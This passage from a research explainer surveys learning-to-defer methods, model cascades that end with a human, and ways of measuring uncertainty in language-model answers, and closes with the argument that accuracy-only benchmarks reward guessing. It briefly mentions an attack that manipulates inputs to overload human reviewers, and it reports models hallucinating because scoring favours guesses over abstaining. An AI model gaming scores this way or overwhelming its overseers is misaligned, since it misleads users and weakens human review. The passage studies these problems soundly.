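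They simulated this 200 times with random groups. Their method beat the comparison of confidence scores by an average of 6.4 percentage points when the loss ignored the correct category whenever the expert was right, which lets the model specialise completely. With the basic loss, it did no better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the gain was about 1 point with a simulated expert who was perfect on some categories and guessed on the rest. It grew to almost 8 points (70.1% against 62.3%) with only 2,000 training images, because one network needs less data than two.

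A more realistic test used labels that about fifty crowd workers had given to each image. A simulated annotator's answers were sampled from these labels and were right about 95% of the time. Mozannar and Sontag's system reached 96.3% accuracy, against 95.1% for a system that compared confidence scores. But it decided only 52% of the images itself, while the other system decided 79%, so the extra 1.2 points came with about 28 more deferrals per 100 images. That is a good trade only if a deferral is less than about 0.04 times as bad as an error, and the experiment did not penalize deferrals.

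Deferral can also make a system less fair than either of its parts. Mozannar and Sontag trained a classifier to detect hate speech and offensive language in tweets, and measured bias as the gap in false alarms between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated fair expert, but 0.449 for a system that chose between them by comparing their confidence. With an expert who made more errors on the other tweets, the system's gap fell to 0.151. Mozannar and Sontag's method did not do significantly better. A developer has to measure the bias of the combined system, since the gaps of the classifier and the expert don't predict it.

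Consistency is also a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it assumes a model that can represent any rule. When the model is limited, training with a consistent loss can miss a classifier and deferral rule that together would make no errors, even if the model could represent them. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) reviews the losses proposed after 2020 and finds that a family of losses for several experts still has this weakness, inherited from the single-expert losses it extends.

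### Records, staff changes and workload

Learning to defer requires cases for which the developer knows both the right answer and what the person decided. Many organisations have only one of the two. For example, if the official record is the person's decision, the developer can't use it to tell when she was wrong.

Mozannar and Sontag had such records for only 5,000 images, and no human labels for the other 50,000. They trained a model on the 5,000 to predict whether the annotator would err, used its predictions to fill in the missing data, and then trained on all the images. This produced the 96.3% above. Filling in the missing data helped only slightly, since they got 96.0%, with fewer deferrals, when they trained on the large set and used only the small one to learn when to defer.

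The records also cover only particular people, so a hospital that trains its system on one radiologist's decisions has to collect new ones when she leaves. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, arguing that people tend to make similar mistakes. Later researchers have built systems that adapt to a new expert from a small sample of her answers. In *Towards Robust Human–AI Decision-Making via Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil (2026) still lists a changing pool of experts as an open problem, along with data that differ from the training data.

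Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Experts Hurt* that adding experts can make the system worse, even though in theory it should help, since the system can always ignore the new ones. They trained a classifier on ImageNet and added simulated dog experts one at a time. Each expert was 85% accurate on five breeds of its own, 75% accurate on other dogs, and no better than chance on everything else. As the number of experts grew, both the classifier and the whole system became less accurate.

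Their explanation extends the arithmetic of the "defer" category to several experts. Each expert has her own "defer" option, so an ordinary category with probability η gets a share of η/(1 + *A*), where *A* is the sum of the experts' accuracies. Suppose the two most likely categories have probabilities of 60% and 40%. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, their shares are 33% and 22%. With ten such experts, they are 6.7% and 4.4%. The order is still correct, but the gap has shrunk from 11 points to about 2, which makes it harder for the network to learn which category is right.

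Liu and colleagues use a training loss that counts, for each case, only the expert the model rates highest among those who were right. If the loss counted the highest-rated expert whether right or wrong, it would jump whenever the top rating passed from an expert who was right to one who was wrong, and training needs a loss that changes smoothly. They prove that their loss is consistent, and they report better accuracy with both simulated and real experts.

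Even a correct rule may send people more cases than they can handle. If a reviewer has time for 30 cases a day, the system should send her the 30 where she adds most, which are often not the ones where the model is least sure. Suppose the model is doubtful about these cases:

| Cases | Model right | Person right | Errors prevented per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 45% | 0.05 |
| 20 | 50% | 95% | 0.45 |
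| 50 | 60% | 80% | 0.20 |

Sending the 30 least confident cases prevents 1.5 errors on average, while sending the 20 cases in the second row and 10 from the third prevents 11. The system can find this allocation by raising *c* until the number of deferrals matches what the reviewer can handle in a day, which here means setting *c* to 0.20.

Other researchers have built workload limits into training. Montreuil points out that an attacker could also manipulate inputs so that the system overloads its human experts or sends queries to the weaker ones. He has developed defences against such attacks.

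### Deferral without retraining

Retraining a large language model each time a new reviewer joins is impractical, so post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged and learn only the deferral rule. Soen and colleagues do this by comparing two reweighted versions of the data, one that gives more weight to cases the model handles well and one that gives more weight to cases the expert handles well. The system defers when a case is sufficiently more typical of the expert's version. They report that the method is competitive with common alternatives and more robust when parts of the data are corrupted. The developer can change the share of deferred cases by adjusting one threshold.

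*No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a system that defers without a trained rule. The system answers when its conformal prediction set contains a single answer. Otherwise, it looks up how accurate each expert has been when choosing among the answers in the set, and asks the most accurate one. If the set is "cat or dog", the question goes to the person who is best at telling cats from dogs, even if she is bad at recognising ships. When an expert joins or leaves, the developer adds or removes her record.

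They tested the method on two sets of images with many human labels. On the first, a version of CIFAR-10, three standard models were between 92% and 94% accurate alone, and the combined system reached up to 99.6%. On the second, where people saw noisy images and the models saw clean ones, the models were 97.5% to 99.1% accurate alone, and the combined system reached up to 99.4%. Each expert consulted received up to 11 times fewer questions than the most accurate person did when the system always asked that person.

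The result probably overstates the method's accuracy somewhat. Bary and colleagues tried many error rates for the conformal sets and reported the one with the highest accuracy, but a real user would have to choose one beforehand. In the main test, they also estimated each expert's strengths from all her answers except the one in question. Accuracy fell gradually when they reduced this information. The method avoids the training but still needs a record of each expert's past answers.

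### Deferral in medicine

Google DeepMind (2023) developed CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral-to-Clinical Workflow) with Google Research and published it in Nature Medicine. CoDoC decides whether to accept an existing diagnostic AI's reading or leave the case to clinicians. It learns at which confidence scores the AI is more reliable than the clinicians, using the AI's score, the clinicians' decision, and the true diagnosis for each past case. It does not need the medical images.

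The main test used mammograms from a UK screening programme, where two readers examine each scan and an arbitration step follows. Compared with this procedure, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives, missed cancers at the same rate, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. On two American datasets, it was more accurate than single radiologists or two AI systems working alone.

The tuberculosis results show the limits of such a system. The researchers combined CoDoC with five commercial tools that read chest X-rays. For three of them, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% without missing more cases. For the other two, the researchers showed that no deferral strategy could have improved the results significantly.

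All these figures come from past data, and Google DeepMind describes the medical settings as hypothetical. The clinicians made their decisions during ordinary work, among all their other cases. In live use, they would mostly see cases the system deferred to them, and might read those more carefully or tire of them sooner.

Two smaller studies also found large savings in clinicians' time. In *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a study of liver scarring, radiologists were better than the model at diagnosing cirrhosis but worse at diagnosing early scarring. A system that combined them reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) compared learning to defer with a version that also used the model's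 uncertainty. In detecting fluid around the lung, the original deferred 69% of patients and the new version deferred 36%. Both had an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of 0.96.

### Passing cases to a larger model

A system can also pass a difficult case to a larger model, which costs more per question than a small one but far less than a person. *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, by Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, distinguishes routing, which picks one model for each query, from cascading, which runs a small model first and moves up to larger ones until an answer is satisfactory. A cascade can use the small model's confidence in its actual answer, but every query incurs the cost of running the small model.

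FrugalGPT (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) proposed several ways to cut the cost of using language models, including a cascade. RouteLLM (2024) trained routers on people's preferences between two models' answers.

Suppose a small model costs 1 per question, a large model 20 and a person 200. Every question goes to the small model, 30% go on to the large one, and 3% end up with the person. The average cost is

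1 + 0.30 × 20 + 0.03 × 200 = 13,

against 20 for sending everything to the large model. The person sees one question in 33 but accounts for almost half of the cost. If 6.5% of the questions reached her instead of 3%, the average would be 20 and the saving would be gone.

This calculation leaves out the cost of errors and assumes that the large model costs no more to run on a hard question than on an easy one. If each error costs 1,000, the cascade's saving of 7 per question is worthwhile only if the cascade makes fewer than 7 additional errors per 1,000 questions.

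#### A cascade that ends with a person

*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) presents a cascade of a small model, a large model and a human expert. The small model answers first, and the system estimates how likely the answer is to be right. If this confidence is high enough, the user gets the answer. Otherwise, the large model answers the question from scratch. At either stage, the system can pass the question to the person if the uncertainty is too high.

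Of several ways to estimate confidence that were compared, the one that worked best prompts a model to judge whether a proposed answer to a question is correct, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no". A calibration step, based on 100 questions with known answers, turns this raw score into a probability.

Either model can do this checking. Using the large model can still save money, because providers charge more for the text a model writes than for the text it reads, which makes checking an answer much cheaper than writing one. Fanconi and van der Schaar assume that written text costs five times as much as text read, and that costs are proportional to model size. For a question of 200 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and an answer of 300, a model with 8 billion parameters would cost 13,600 units to write the answer and about 4,000 to check one. If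 a 1-billion-parameter model writes the first answer for 1,700 units and the large model checks it, the cascade is cheaper than the large model alone as long as fewer than about 58% of questions need a new answer from the large model.

They ran this pair of models, both from the Llama family, on four multiple-choice tests and measured the accuracy gained per unit of extra cost, using the gain from replacing the small model with the large one as the baseline. When the large model did the checking, the cascade's gain was 118% higher than the baseline on easy school science questions and 38% higher on harder ones. On two sets of medical exam questions, the differences were +6% and −4%, both within the margin of error. When the small model checked its own answers, the same method did slightly worse than the baseline on all four tests. So the cascade's advantage depended on a good checker and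 fairly easy questions.

The cascade then has to decide when to involve the person. Fanconi and van der Schaar combine everything into one quantity to minimise:

P(wrong answer given) + λ₁ · E[computing cost] + λ₂ · P(passing to the person).

With λ₂ set at 0.1, each call to the person counts as a tenth of an error. The person's mistakes are not counted, so this last step is a form of Chow's rule.

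The system calls the person when the calibration step produces a wide range for the probability that the answer is right, not simply when the answer is likely to be wrong. If the calibration shows clearly that the large model's answer has only a 50% chance of being right, the range is narrow and the user receives the answer. The developers acknowledge that other measures of uncertainty need testing.

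In a simulation with 1,000 questions per test, the system adjusted its thresholds whenever it passed a question on and learned the correct answer. The cascade did better overall than either model alone on three of the four tests, and the result on the fourth, one of the medical tests, was unclear. *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-Effective Human–AI Decision-Making* (2025), the later conference version, added MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and again found gains in most cases.

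Setting the thresholds usually requires labelled questions. In *C3PO*, Valkanas et al. (2025) tune a cascade without labels while limiting its cost. They report better accuracy and lower cost than other cascades on several reasoning tests. Hou, Park and colleagues study a telecommunications cascade that runs from a small local model to a larger cloud model and then to human experts. The cascade minimises average cost while keeping what they call misalignment cost within a limit.

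#### Reasoning models and slow answers

In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models make few errors but can take a minute or two per question. Zellinger and Thomson used the length of the chain as a measure of doubt, since answers that follow longer chains are more likely to be wrong. To defer 10% of questions, the system hands off the 10% with the longest chains.

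Zellinger and Thomson tested three models on 500 of the hardest questions from MATH, a set of competition problems. Qwen3-235B was wrong on 2.8% of them. When it deferred 7.5% of the questions, its error rate on the rest fell to about 1%. DeepSeek R1's error rate fell from 5.8% to about 3% when it deferred up to 20%. Deferral did not lower the error rate of OpenAI's o3, which was wrong on 3.8%. Zellinger and Thomson suspect that OpenAI's training has weakened the link between length and difficulty, but they had no way to check this.

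The counts behind these percentages are small. An error rate of 2.8% is 14 wrong answers. Deferring 7.5% of the questions sends the person about 38, of which roughly 9 were errors, so she reviews about four questions for each error she prevents. That is a good rate when errors are serious, but a few different answers would change it noticeably.

To save time, Zellinger and Thomson then put a faster model, Llama 3.1 405B, in front of the reasoning model. Llama answers in 12 seconds on average, compared with 126 for Qwen3 and 90 for R1, but it gets 31% of these questions wrong. The system prompts Llama to estimate how likely its answer is to be right and compares that estimate with two thresholds. If the estimate is above the higher threshold, the user gets Llama's answer. If it is between the two, the question goes to the reasoning model. If it is below the lower one, the question goes straight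 to the person without waiting for the reasoning model. Zellinger and Thomson call this last step "failing fast".

The time saved was smaller than a simple calculation gives, because the questions that the fast model passes on are harder than average and the reasoning model takes longer over them. Zellinger and Thomson call this "latency drag". If half of the questions skip Qwen3, the average time should fall by 40%, from 125.9 seconds to about 75 (12.4 + 0.5 × 125.9), but it fell by 28%. For R1, the same calculation gives 36%, and the actual saving was 26%. The same effect would raise the average in the worked example above from 13 to 16 if the 30% of questions that reach the large model cost 30 each rather than 20.

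Using the fast model also lowered accuracy. Zellinger and Thomson averaged accuracy on the non-deferred questions over all deferral rates from 0% to 20%. For Qwen3 alone, the average was 99%. When the fast model handled 60% of the questions without Qwen3, time fell by 38% and cost by 12%, but the average dropped to 93%. They describe the system as keeping more than 90% of this average, but the error rate rose from about 1% to about 7%. With R1, which was more expensive to run, the same arrangement cut costs by 46% and lowered average accuracy from 96% to 91%.

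All these results assume that the person answers every deferred question instantly and correctly. Zellinger and Thomson warn of an "accuracy drag" if people also find the deferred questions harder than average. In that case, a person's average accuracy is a poor guide to how much she will help, and the developer needs to know her accuracy on the deferred questions.

They doubt that learning to defer is practical for large language models, at least in the form that adapts the model to the person, because most users reach these models through a provider's interface and cannot retrain them. They would rather choose the person to suit the model. For example, they think an entrance test for mathematicians should contain only problems that require ingenuity, because the model already handles the routine ones and a good mathematician may do badly on them out of boredom. They have not tested this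 idea.

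## How is uncertainty measured when answers are free text?

A language model writing free text computes a probability for each token, not for the meaning of the whole answer. Unlike a classifier, it has no fixed list of categories whose probabilities could serve as its confidence. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" all answer the same question correctly, and the model divides its probability among them and many other phrasings. Each phrasing can therefore have a low probability even when nearly all the likely ones mean Paris.

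Long answers add a second difficulty because they are often partly right. A biography may give the correct birth year but the wrong university, and a reader can't tell from one score for the whole text which claim to check. Some questions also have several correct answers. If a woman is both a comedian and a writer, two answers about her profession can differ without either being wrong.

Researchers have tried five kinds of signal:

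| Signal | What it measures | Access it needs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | How likely the model's own words were | The probabilities behind the output | Almost none |
| Stated confidence | The number or phrase the model gives when asked | Text only | A few words of output |
| Self-judgement | The probability of "true" when the model sees its own answer | The probability of one token | One short extra query |
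| Agreement among samples | How often repeated answers have the same meaning | Text only | Usually 5 to 10 extra answers, plus comparisons |
| Probes | What a small classifier predicts from the model's internal activations | The inside of the model | Labelled examples, then almost none |

### Probabilities of the words

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product shrinks as the answer gets longer. Ten tokens at 90% each give 35%, and thirty give 4%, even if the extra twenty only turn a short answer into a polite sentence. Many researchers therefore use the average log-probability per token, which is the same for both answers. Other measures use the probability of the least likely token, or how widely the model spread its probability over alternatives at each step.

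These scores cannot distinguish doubt about an answer's meaning from doubt about its wording. They may also be unavailable, because providers of closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude may reveal only part of the information needed to compute them, as Ashby and colleagues note.

### Asking the model

A user can ask for a number, or for a phrase such as "fairly sure", along with the answer. This works with any chatbot, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer and often ranks answers poorly, as it did in the CogBattery tests. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) compared stated confidence with scores based on token probabilities in more than 50 models. The token-probability scores were significantly better at both calibration and discrimination.

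Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a different method, known as P(True). The model first samples several answers to a question. The prompt then lists these samples, followed by the model's main answer and a multiple-choice question about whether that answer is true or false. The confidence score is the probability that the model gives to the option "true", so the model never has to write down a number. The prompt can also include up to 20 solved examples that show whether each proposed answer was right. Later versions often leave out the samples, which reduces the method to one short query. Fanconi and van der Schaar's cascade used a check of this kind.

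Kadavath and colleagues also trained a model to predict, from a question, whether it would answer correctly. That idea led to the probes described below.

### Asking the same question ten times

If a question has only one right answer and a model gives a different answer every time, most of those answers must be wrong. Self-consistency methods use this fact, and their main problem is deciding when two answers are the same. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, Nature, 2024) presents the best-known solution. It aims to detect what it calls confabulations, which are wrong answers that change for no good reason. For example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one, although the instructions are identical.

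Their method has four steps.

1. The model answers the question ten times at a setting that lets it choose less likely words. It also answers once at a setting that keeps it close to its most likely words, and the researchers grade this answer.
2. A language model checks whether pairs of answers imply each other in the context of the question. If each implies the other, they go into the same group. A new answer needs checking against only one member of each existing group.
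3. The system estimates the probability of each group. It adds up the probabilities of the answers in the group or, if it can't see them, uses the group's share of the ten samples.
4. It computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of each group.

Suppose the question is when a bridge opened, and six answers mean 1932, three mean 1934 and one means 1929. The semantic entropy is

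−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats.

If all ten answers meant 1932, the semantic entropy would be 0, and if all ten had different meanings, it would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats (a nat is the unit of entropy when the logarithms are natural). Entropy computed over the exact wording could be 2.30 nats even if all ten answers meant 1932, because the model might phrase each one differently. The system abstains, or warns the user, when the semantic entropy is above a threshold.

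The system has to compare the ten extra answers as well as generate them. It compares nine pairs if all ten agree and 45 if they all differ, with up to two checks per pair. The grouping can also go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, the model correctly answered with a full date, and the samples gave either that date or only the year. The checker put the full dates and the years in separate groups, so the system flagged a correct answer.

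Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and simple mathematics. The models answered from memory, without the passages that come with some of the questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over the wording. But semantic entropy measures only variation between answers, so it is 0 for a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times.

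Semantic entropy also gives one score to the question rather than one to each answer. In the bridge example, the answers 1932 and 1929 share the score of 0.90, although one is six times as common as the other. *Geometric Uncertainty for Detecting and Correcting Hallucinations in LLMs* (Phillips, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measures uncertainty about both the question (global) and each answer (local). The method converts each sampled answer into a point, so that answers with similar meanings lie close together. The question's score is the volume that the points span, and each answer's score measures how unusual it is. The system can then return the least unusual answer instead of abstaining. The paper reports results similar to or better than those of earlier methods on short questions, and better results on medical ones.

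### Reading the model's activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a model's answer is right from its activations, the lists of numbers the model computes as it processes text. As a comparison, Farquhar and colleagues trained a probe on the model's final activations, using 400 questions with known answers per dataset. Its average AUROC was 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Since this was a basic probe with little training data, the result is better evidence of how hard it is to transfer probes to new questions than of how well probes can perform.

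Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty*, measure uncertainty from a model's activations without training a classifier. The model answers ten times, and each answer gives one vector of activations, taken from the middle layer at the last token. The researchers compute the effective rank of the ten vectors, which is roughly the number of different directions in which they point. The rank is 1 if the vectors are identical and 10 if they are perpendicular and equally long. On three open models, the average AUROC was between 0.755 and 0.777, at most about 0.005 higher than semantic entropy's. The method doesn't require comparing the answers' meanings, but it needs ten answers and access to the model's activations.

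### Which signal ranks short answers best?

Farquhar and colleagues noticed that P(True) improved with the size of the model and suggested that it might become more competitive in very capable ones. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) tested both methods on GPT-4.1, a much stronger model than those in the earlier study, and P(True) had the higher AUROC on three of four sets of questions:

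| Questions | P(True) | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (school science) | 0.895 | 0.625 |
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.743 | 0.614 |
| Natural Questions (searches typed into Google) | 0.715 | 0.646 |
| SimpleQA (short, difficult factual questions) | 0.632 | 0.754 |

One plausible explanation is that a model that lacks an obscure fact can't check an answer against it, but its guesses vary, so repeated sampling reveals the gap in its knowledge. On easier questions, the model may have the knowledge to catch its own mistakes, and the errors that remain may be ones it repeats across samples. The study doesn't establish this, but the table shows that a developer can't choose a method from its average score. A random forest, a classifier trained on labelled answers, beat both methods on all four sets, with AUROCs from 0.770 to 0.906. Its lead on SciQ was small, though, and training it requires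 graded answers.

Agreement among samples did better with small models. One test in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) used a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that reasoned before answering. Counting the distinct meanings among the samples (3 in the bridge example) gave an AUROC of 0.81. SelfCheckGPT, which checks whether an answer is consistent with other samples, had 0.75, and the probability of the whole answer had 0.67.

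Sampling's advantage seems to grow with answer length. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods on models that answer questions about images. On long open-ended answers, sampling methods did best, but sampling ten more answers took 11 times as much computation as answering once. P(True) was the alternative that needed less computation. Stated confidence was close to chance, and the token-probability scores were mostly below 0.6. Ashby and colleagues also found that methods without token probabilities had their largest advantage in open-ended text.

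### When the grader prefers short answers

An AUROC for free text depends on how researchers decide which answers are correct. To save time, they often use a program that counts the words each answer shares with a reference answer. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) showed in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that this scoring can make a poor method of measuring uncertainty look good.

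One question in the study by Farquhar and colleagues asks which European country has fado as its national music, and the reference answer is "Portugal". A common measure of word overlap, the F1 version of ROUGE-L, takes the harmonic mean of the share of the reference that appears in the answer and the share of the answer that appears in the reference. The answer "Portugal" scores 1. "Fado is the national music of Portugal" contains the whole reference, but only one of its seven words matches, so it scores 0.25 and is marked wrong under the usual cut-off of 0.5. The longer answer also tends to have a lower total probability, so a method that uses this probability gives it low confidence and is credited with detecting an error that doesn't exist.

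Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets, and graded the answers in seven ways. The ranking of the methods changed with the grader. Answer length alone, included as a baseline, was competitive with the real methods under word-overlap grading but came last when another language model judged the answers. Four people also graded each of 450 answers, and the language-model judges agreed best with their verdicts.

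They also prove that grading errors unrelated to the uncertainty score pull every AUROC towards 0.5 but favour no method. If the errors depend on something that also affects the score, such as length, they systematically help some methods and hurt others. Removing length from the comparison leaves other such factors. A judge may favour a certain writing style, and if the same model both judges the answers and scores its own confidence, its mistakes in the two roles may coincide.

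Small differences between methods mean little when answers are graded by word overlap, because answer length can bias the grades. Wang and colleagues graded answers with ROUGE-L and a cut-off of 0.5, and their method's lead over semantic entropy was only 0.005, which a modest bias could erase. However, length can also be a real sign of difficulty. Zellinger and Thomson found that reasoning models made more errors after longer chains of thought. This finding avoids the grading bias because the length of the reasoning is separate from the length of the final answer.

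### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

Comparing whole samples doesn't work well when each answer is a paragraph. Farquhar and colleagues point out that one sample may describe a person's family and the next her profession, so the samples differ although neither is wrong. They instead split the text into factual claims and, for each claim, had a model write questions that the claim would answer. The original model then answered each question three more times, and the claim's score was the semantic entropy of those answers. On 150 claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people, this method ranked claims better than P(True) or asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

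*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on a larger scale and found that it did worst. The tests used five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, on 500 biographies and 400 questions about science and geography. The best question-based method reached an AUROC of 0.56 to 0.65, depending on the model and dataset. Asking for a stated confidence did better, and the best methods overall reached 0.67 to 0.80.

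They explain the poor result with the example claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor". If the model is asked what her profession was, it may correctly answer comedian, writer or presenter, and the score falls even though the claim is true. If it is asked whether she was an actor, the question already contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues had used larger claims that combine several facts, which are easier to turn into questions with one answer.

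A simpler method was among the best. The model writes ten more full answers, and a second model estimates the probability that each of them implies the claim. The score is the average,

*c* = (1/*m*) Σ P(sample *j* implies the claim),

where *m* is the number of samples. If six of ten other biographies clearly give the same birth year and the rest don't mention it, the score is about 0.6. For an answer with 25 claims, this takes 250 comparisons. Splitting all ten samples into claims too, and comparing every claim with every other, would take 6,250. More complicated methods that analyse the network of links between claims and samples scored about the same as the simple average. Five samples were nearly as good as ten.

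Scoring whole sentences worked less well, because a sentence can contain both true and false claims. The scores were also poorly calibrated in general, but a system can still rank claims by score, delete the lowest and rewrite the answer with the rest. When Bouchard and colleagues dropped the lower-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. In an answer with 100 claims, that would remove about 23 false claims but also 27 true ones.

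### Choosing what to delete, with a guarantee

Bouchard and colleagues deleted a fixed share of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead set the threshold for deleting claims so that the remaining text is entirely correct with a chosen probability. They adapted the conformal approach described earlier for multiple-choice questions.

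GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. It then writes five more answers and scores each claim by how many of them contain it, using the model's stated confidence to break ties. A person checks every claim in the labelled examples. For each example, the system then finds the lowest score threshold such that no false claims remain at that threshold or any higher one.

Suppose an answer has five claims scored 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the claims scored 3 and 1 are false. The threshold for this answer is 4, because the false claim scored 3 must be removed. That threshold also removes the true claim scored 2.

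With 49 labelled examples, the system has 49 such thresholds. For a 20% chance of error, it uses the 40th lowest, because 80% of 50 (49 + 1) is 40. As with the multiple-choice cut-off, a new question's threshold then has an 80% chance of being no higher than the 40th. If it is no higher, deleting every claim that scores below the 40th leaves no false claims. The model then joins the remaining claims into readable text.

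An 80% guarantee therefore means that at least 80% of the shortened answers contain no false claim at all, which is much stricter than 80% of claims being true. An empty answer counts as correct, so the guarantee alone does not ensure that the answers are useful. Mohri and Hashimoto measured how much was left:

| Task | Fully correct before | Fully correct after | Claims deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
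| Biographies | 25–30% | About 80% | About half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | About a quarter |
| Competition mathematics | About 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

The method removed about half of the claims from most biographies, rather than simply erasing the difficult biographies. One original biography described a Romanian activist's party, his campaigns and his work as a historian. The shortened version kept his name, his dates and his description as a political activist from Bessarabia. It was correct but gave little information about what he had done.

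These results rest on 50 questions per task, which the researchers checked themselves. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of labelled examples. With so few examples, the actual rate had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so a developer who aims for 80% could easily end up near 70%. Mohri and Hashimoto also tried guaranteeing that a certain share of the claims, rather than all of them, was true, but this kept few additional claims.

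In mathematics, methods that filter out doubtful claims treat each step of a solution as a claim. Deleting a doubtful step can leave a gap in the argument even if every remaining statement is true, so a filtered answer can be correct without being a complete solution.

### Finding the error within one answer

A reviewer with one long document needs scores that separate its right parts from its wrong parts. An experiment that pools claims from many answers can overstate how well scores do this. For example, if a model is confident throughout its easy answers and doubtful throughout its hard ones, the pooled AUROC may be high even though the scores don't help locate the errors within any one answer.

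Amit and colleagues measured both, using tasks with one exact answer that a program can check piece by piece. In one task, the model multiplies two matrices, and the program checks every number. In others, the model lists all the animals in a passage in order, or replaces each letter in a long DNA sequence with its complementary letter. This avoids the disputes over grading, but the tasks look little like ordinary writing.

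For many models, the AUROC within a single answer was only 0.45 to 0.7. The scores were more informative for larger pieces, such as a whole row of a matrix, than for single numbers. A reviewer could use them to choose which rows to recalculate, but they would help much less in finding the wrong number within a row.

Errors also tended to come in groups. When 15% of the earlier pieces were wrong, the chance that a later piece was right fell to about 50%. To find out whether the earlier errors caused the later ones, Amit and colleagues edited the models' partial answers to the DNA task and had them continue. Inserting errors into a correct beginning lowered later accuracy, and correcting errors raised it, but by less. Flagging an early error could therefore prevent later ones too.

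Reasoning made the answers more accurate but made the confidence scores worse at picking out the remaining errors. Amit and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions that reason before answering, and also prompted the ordinary models to think step by step. The share of correct pieces rose by 78% in relative terms, while the AUROC fell by 23%. The reasoning versions were also better calibrated, but only because they were more accurate.

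### Essays, plans and advice

Nearly all the evidence above comes from questions whose answers someone can look up or calculate. Santilli and colleagues limited their tests to question answering because open-ended tasks such as summarization are hard to grade objectively, even for people. Lin and colleagues report that most research on uncertainty in language models still concerns single questions and answers. These experiments don't show how well the signals would work on essays, plans or advice. Some of the assumptions behind the signals would not hold for those tasks.

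Claim-level methods need claims that are either true or false. Bouchard and colleagues removed subjective claims before computing their scores, and Mohri and Hashimoto counted them as correct. An essay may consist largely of subjective claims. Agreement among samples is also harder to interpret for essays, because ten good essays on the same question can reach different conclusions.

A plan can fail even if every statement in it is true, because the steps are in the wrong order or one is missing. A method that scores only the claims in the text can't flag a missing step, and deleting a doubtful step may make the plan worse. Advice often depends on facts the user didn't mention, such as another medicine she takes. The model may give the same advice ten times, and any confidence score computed from those answers will be high, even though the missing fact would change the advice.

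## Can models be trained to say they do not know?

The methods described so far leave the model unchanged and add a threshold, extra queries or another decision-maker. A developer can also train the model to write "I don't know" when it would otherwise be wrong. The way most tests award points works against this, and so does the first stage of training, in which a model learns to produce plausible text.

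### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. Most tests of language models award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and abstaining earns none. Guessing scores better on average whenever the chance of being right is above zero. OpenAI's plain-language summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, uses a birthday as its example. A random date is right about once in 365 tries, so over thousands of questions a model that guesses dates outscores one that says it does not know.

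Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (repairs to real software). Nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model marks answers out of ten, and under the marking guide "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

Scoring models only on accuracy can favor one that makes more errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but its accuracy is slightly lower, so a leaderboard that lists only accuracy ranks it below o4-mini.

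### A penalty for errors

Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*)

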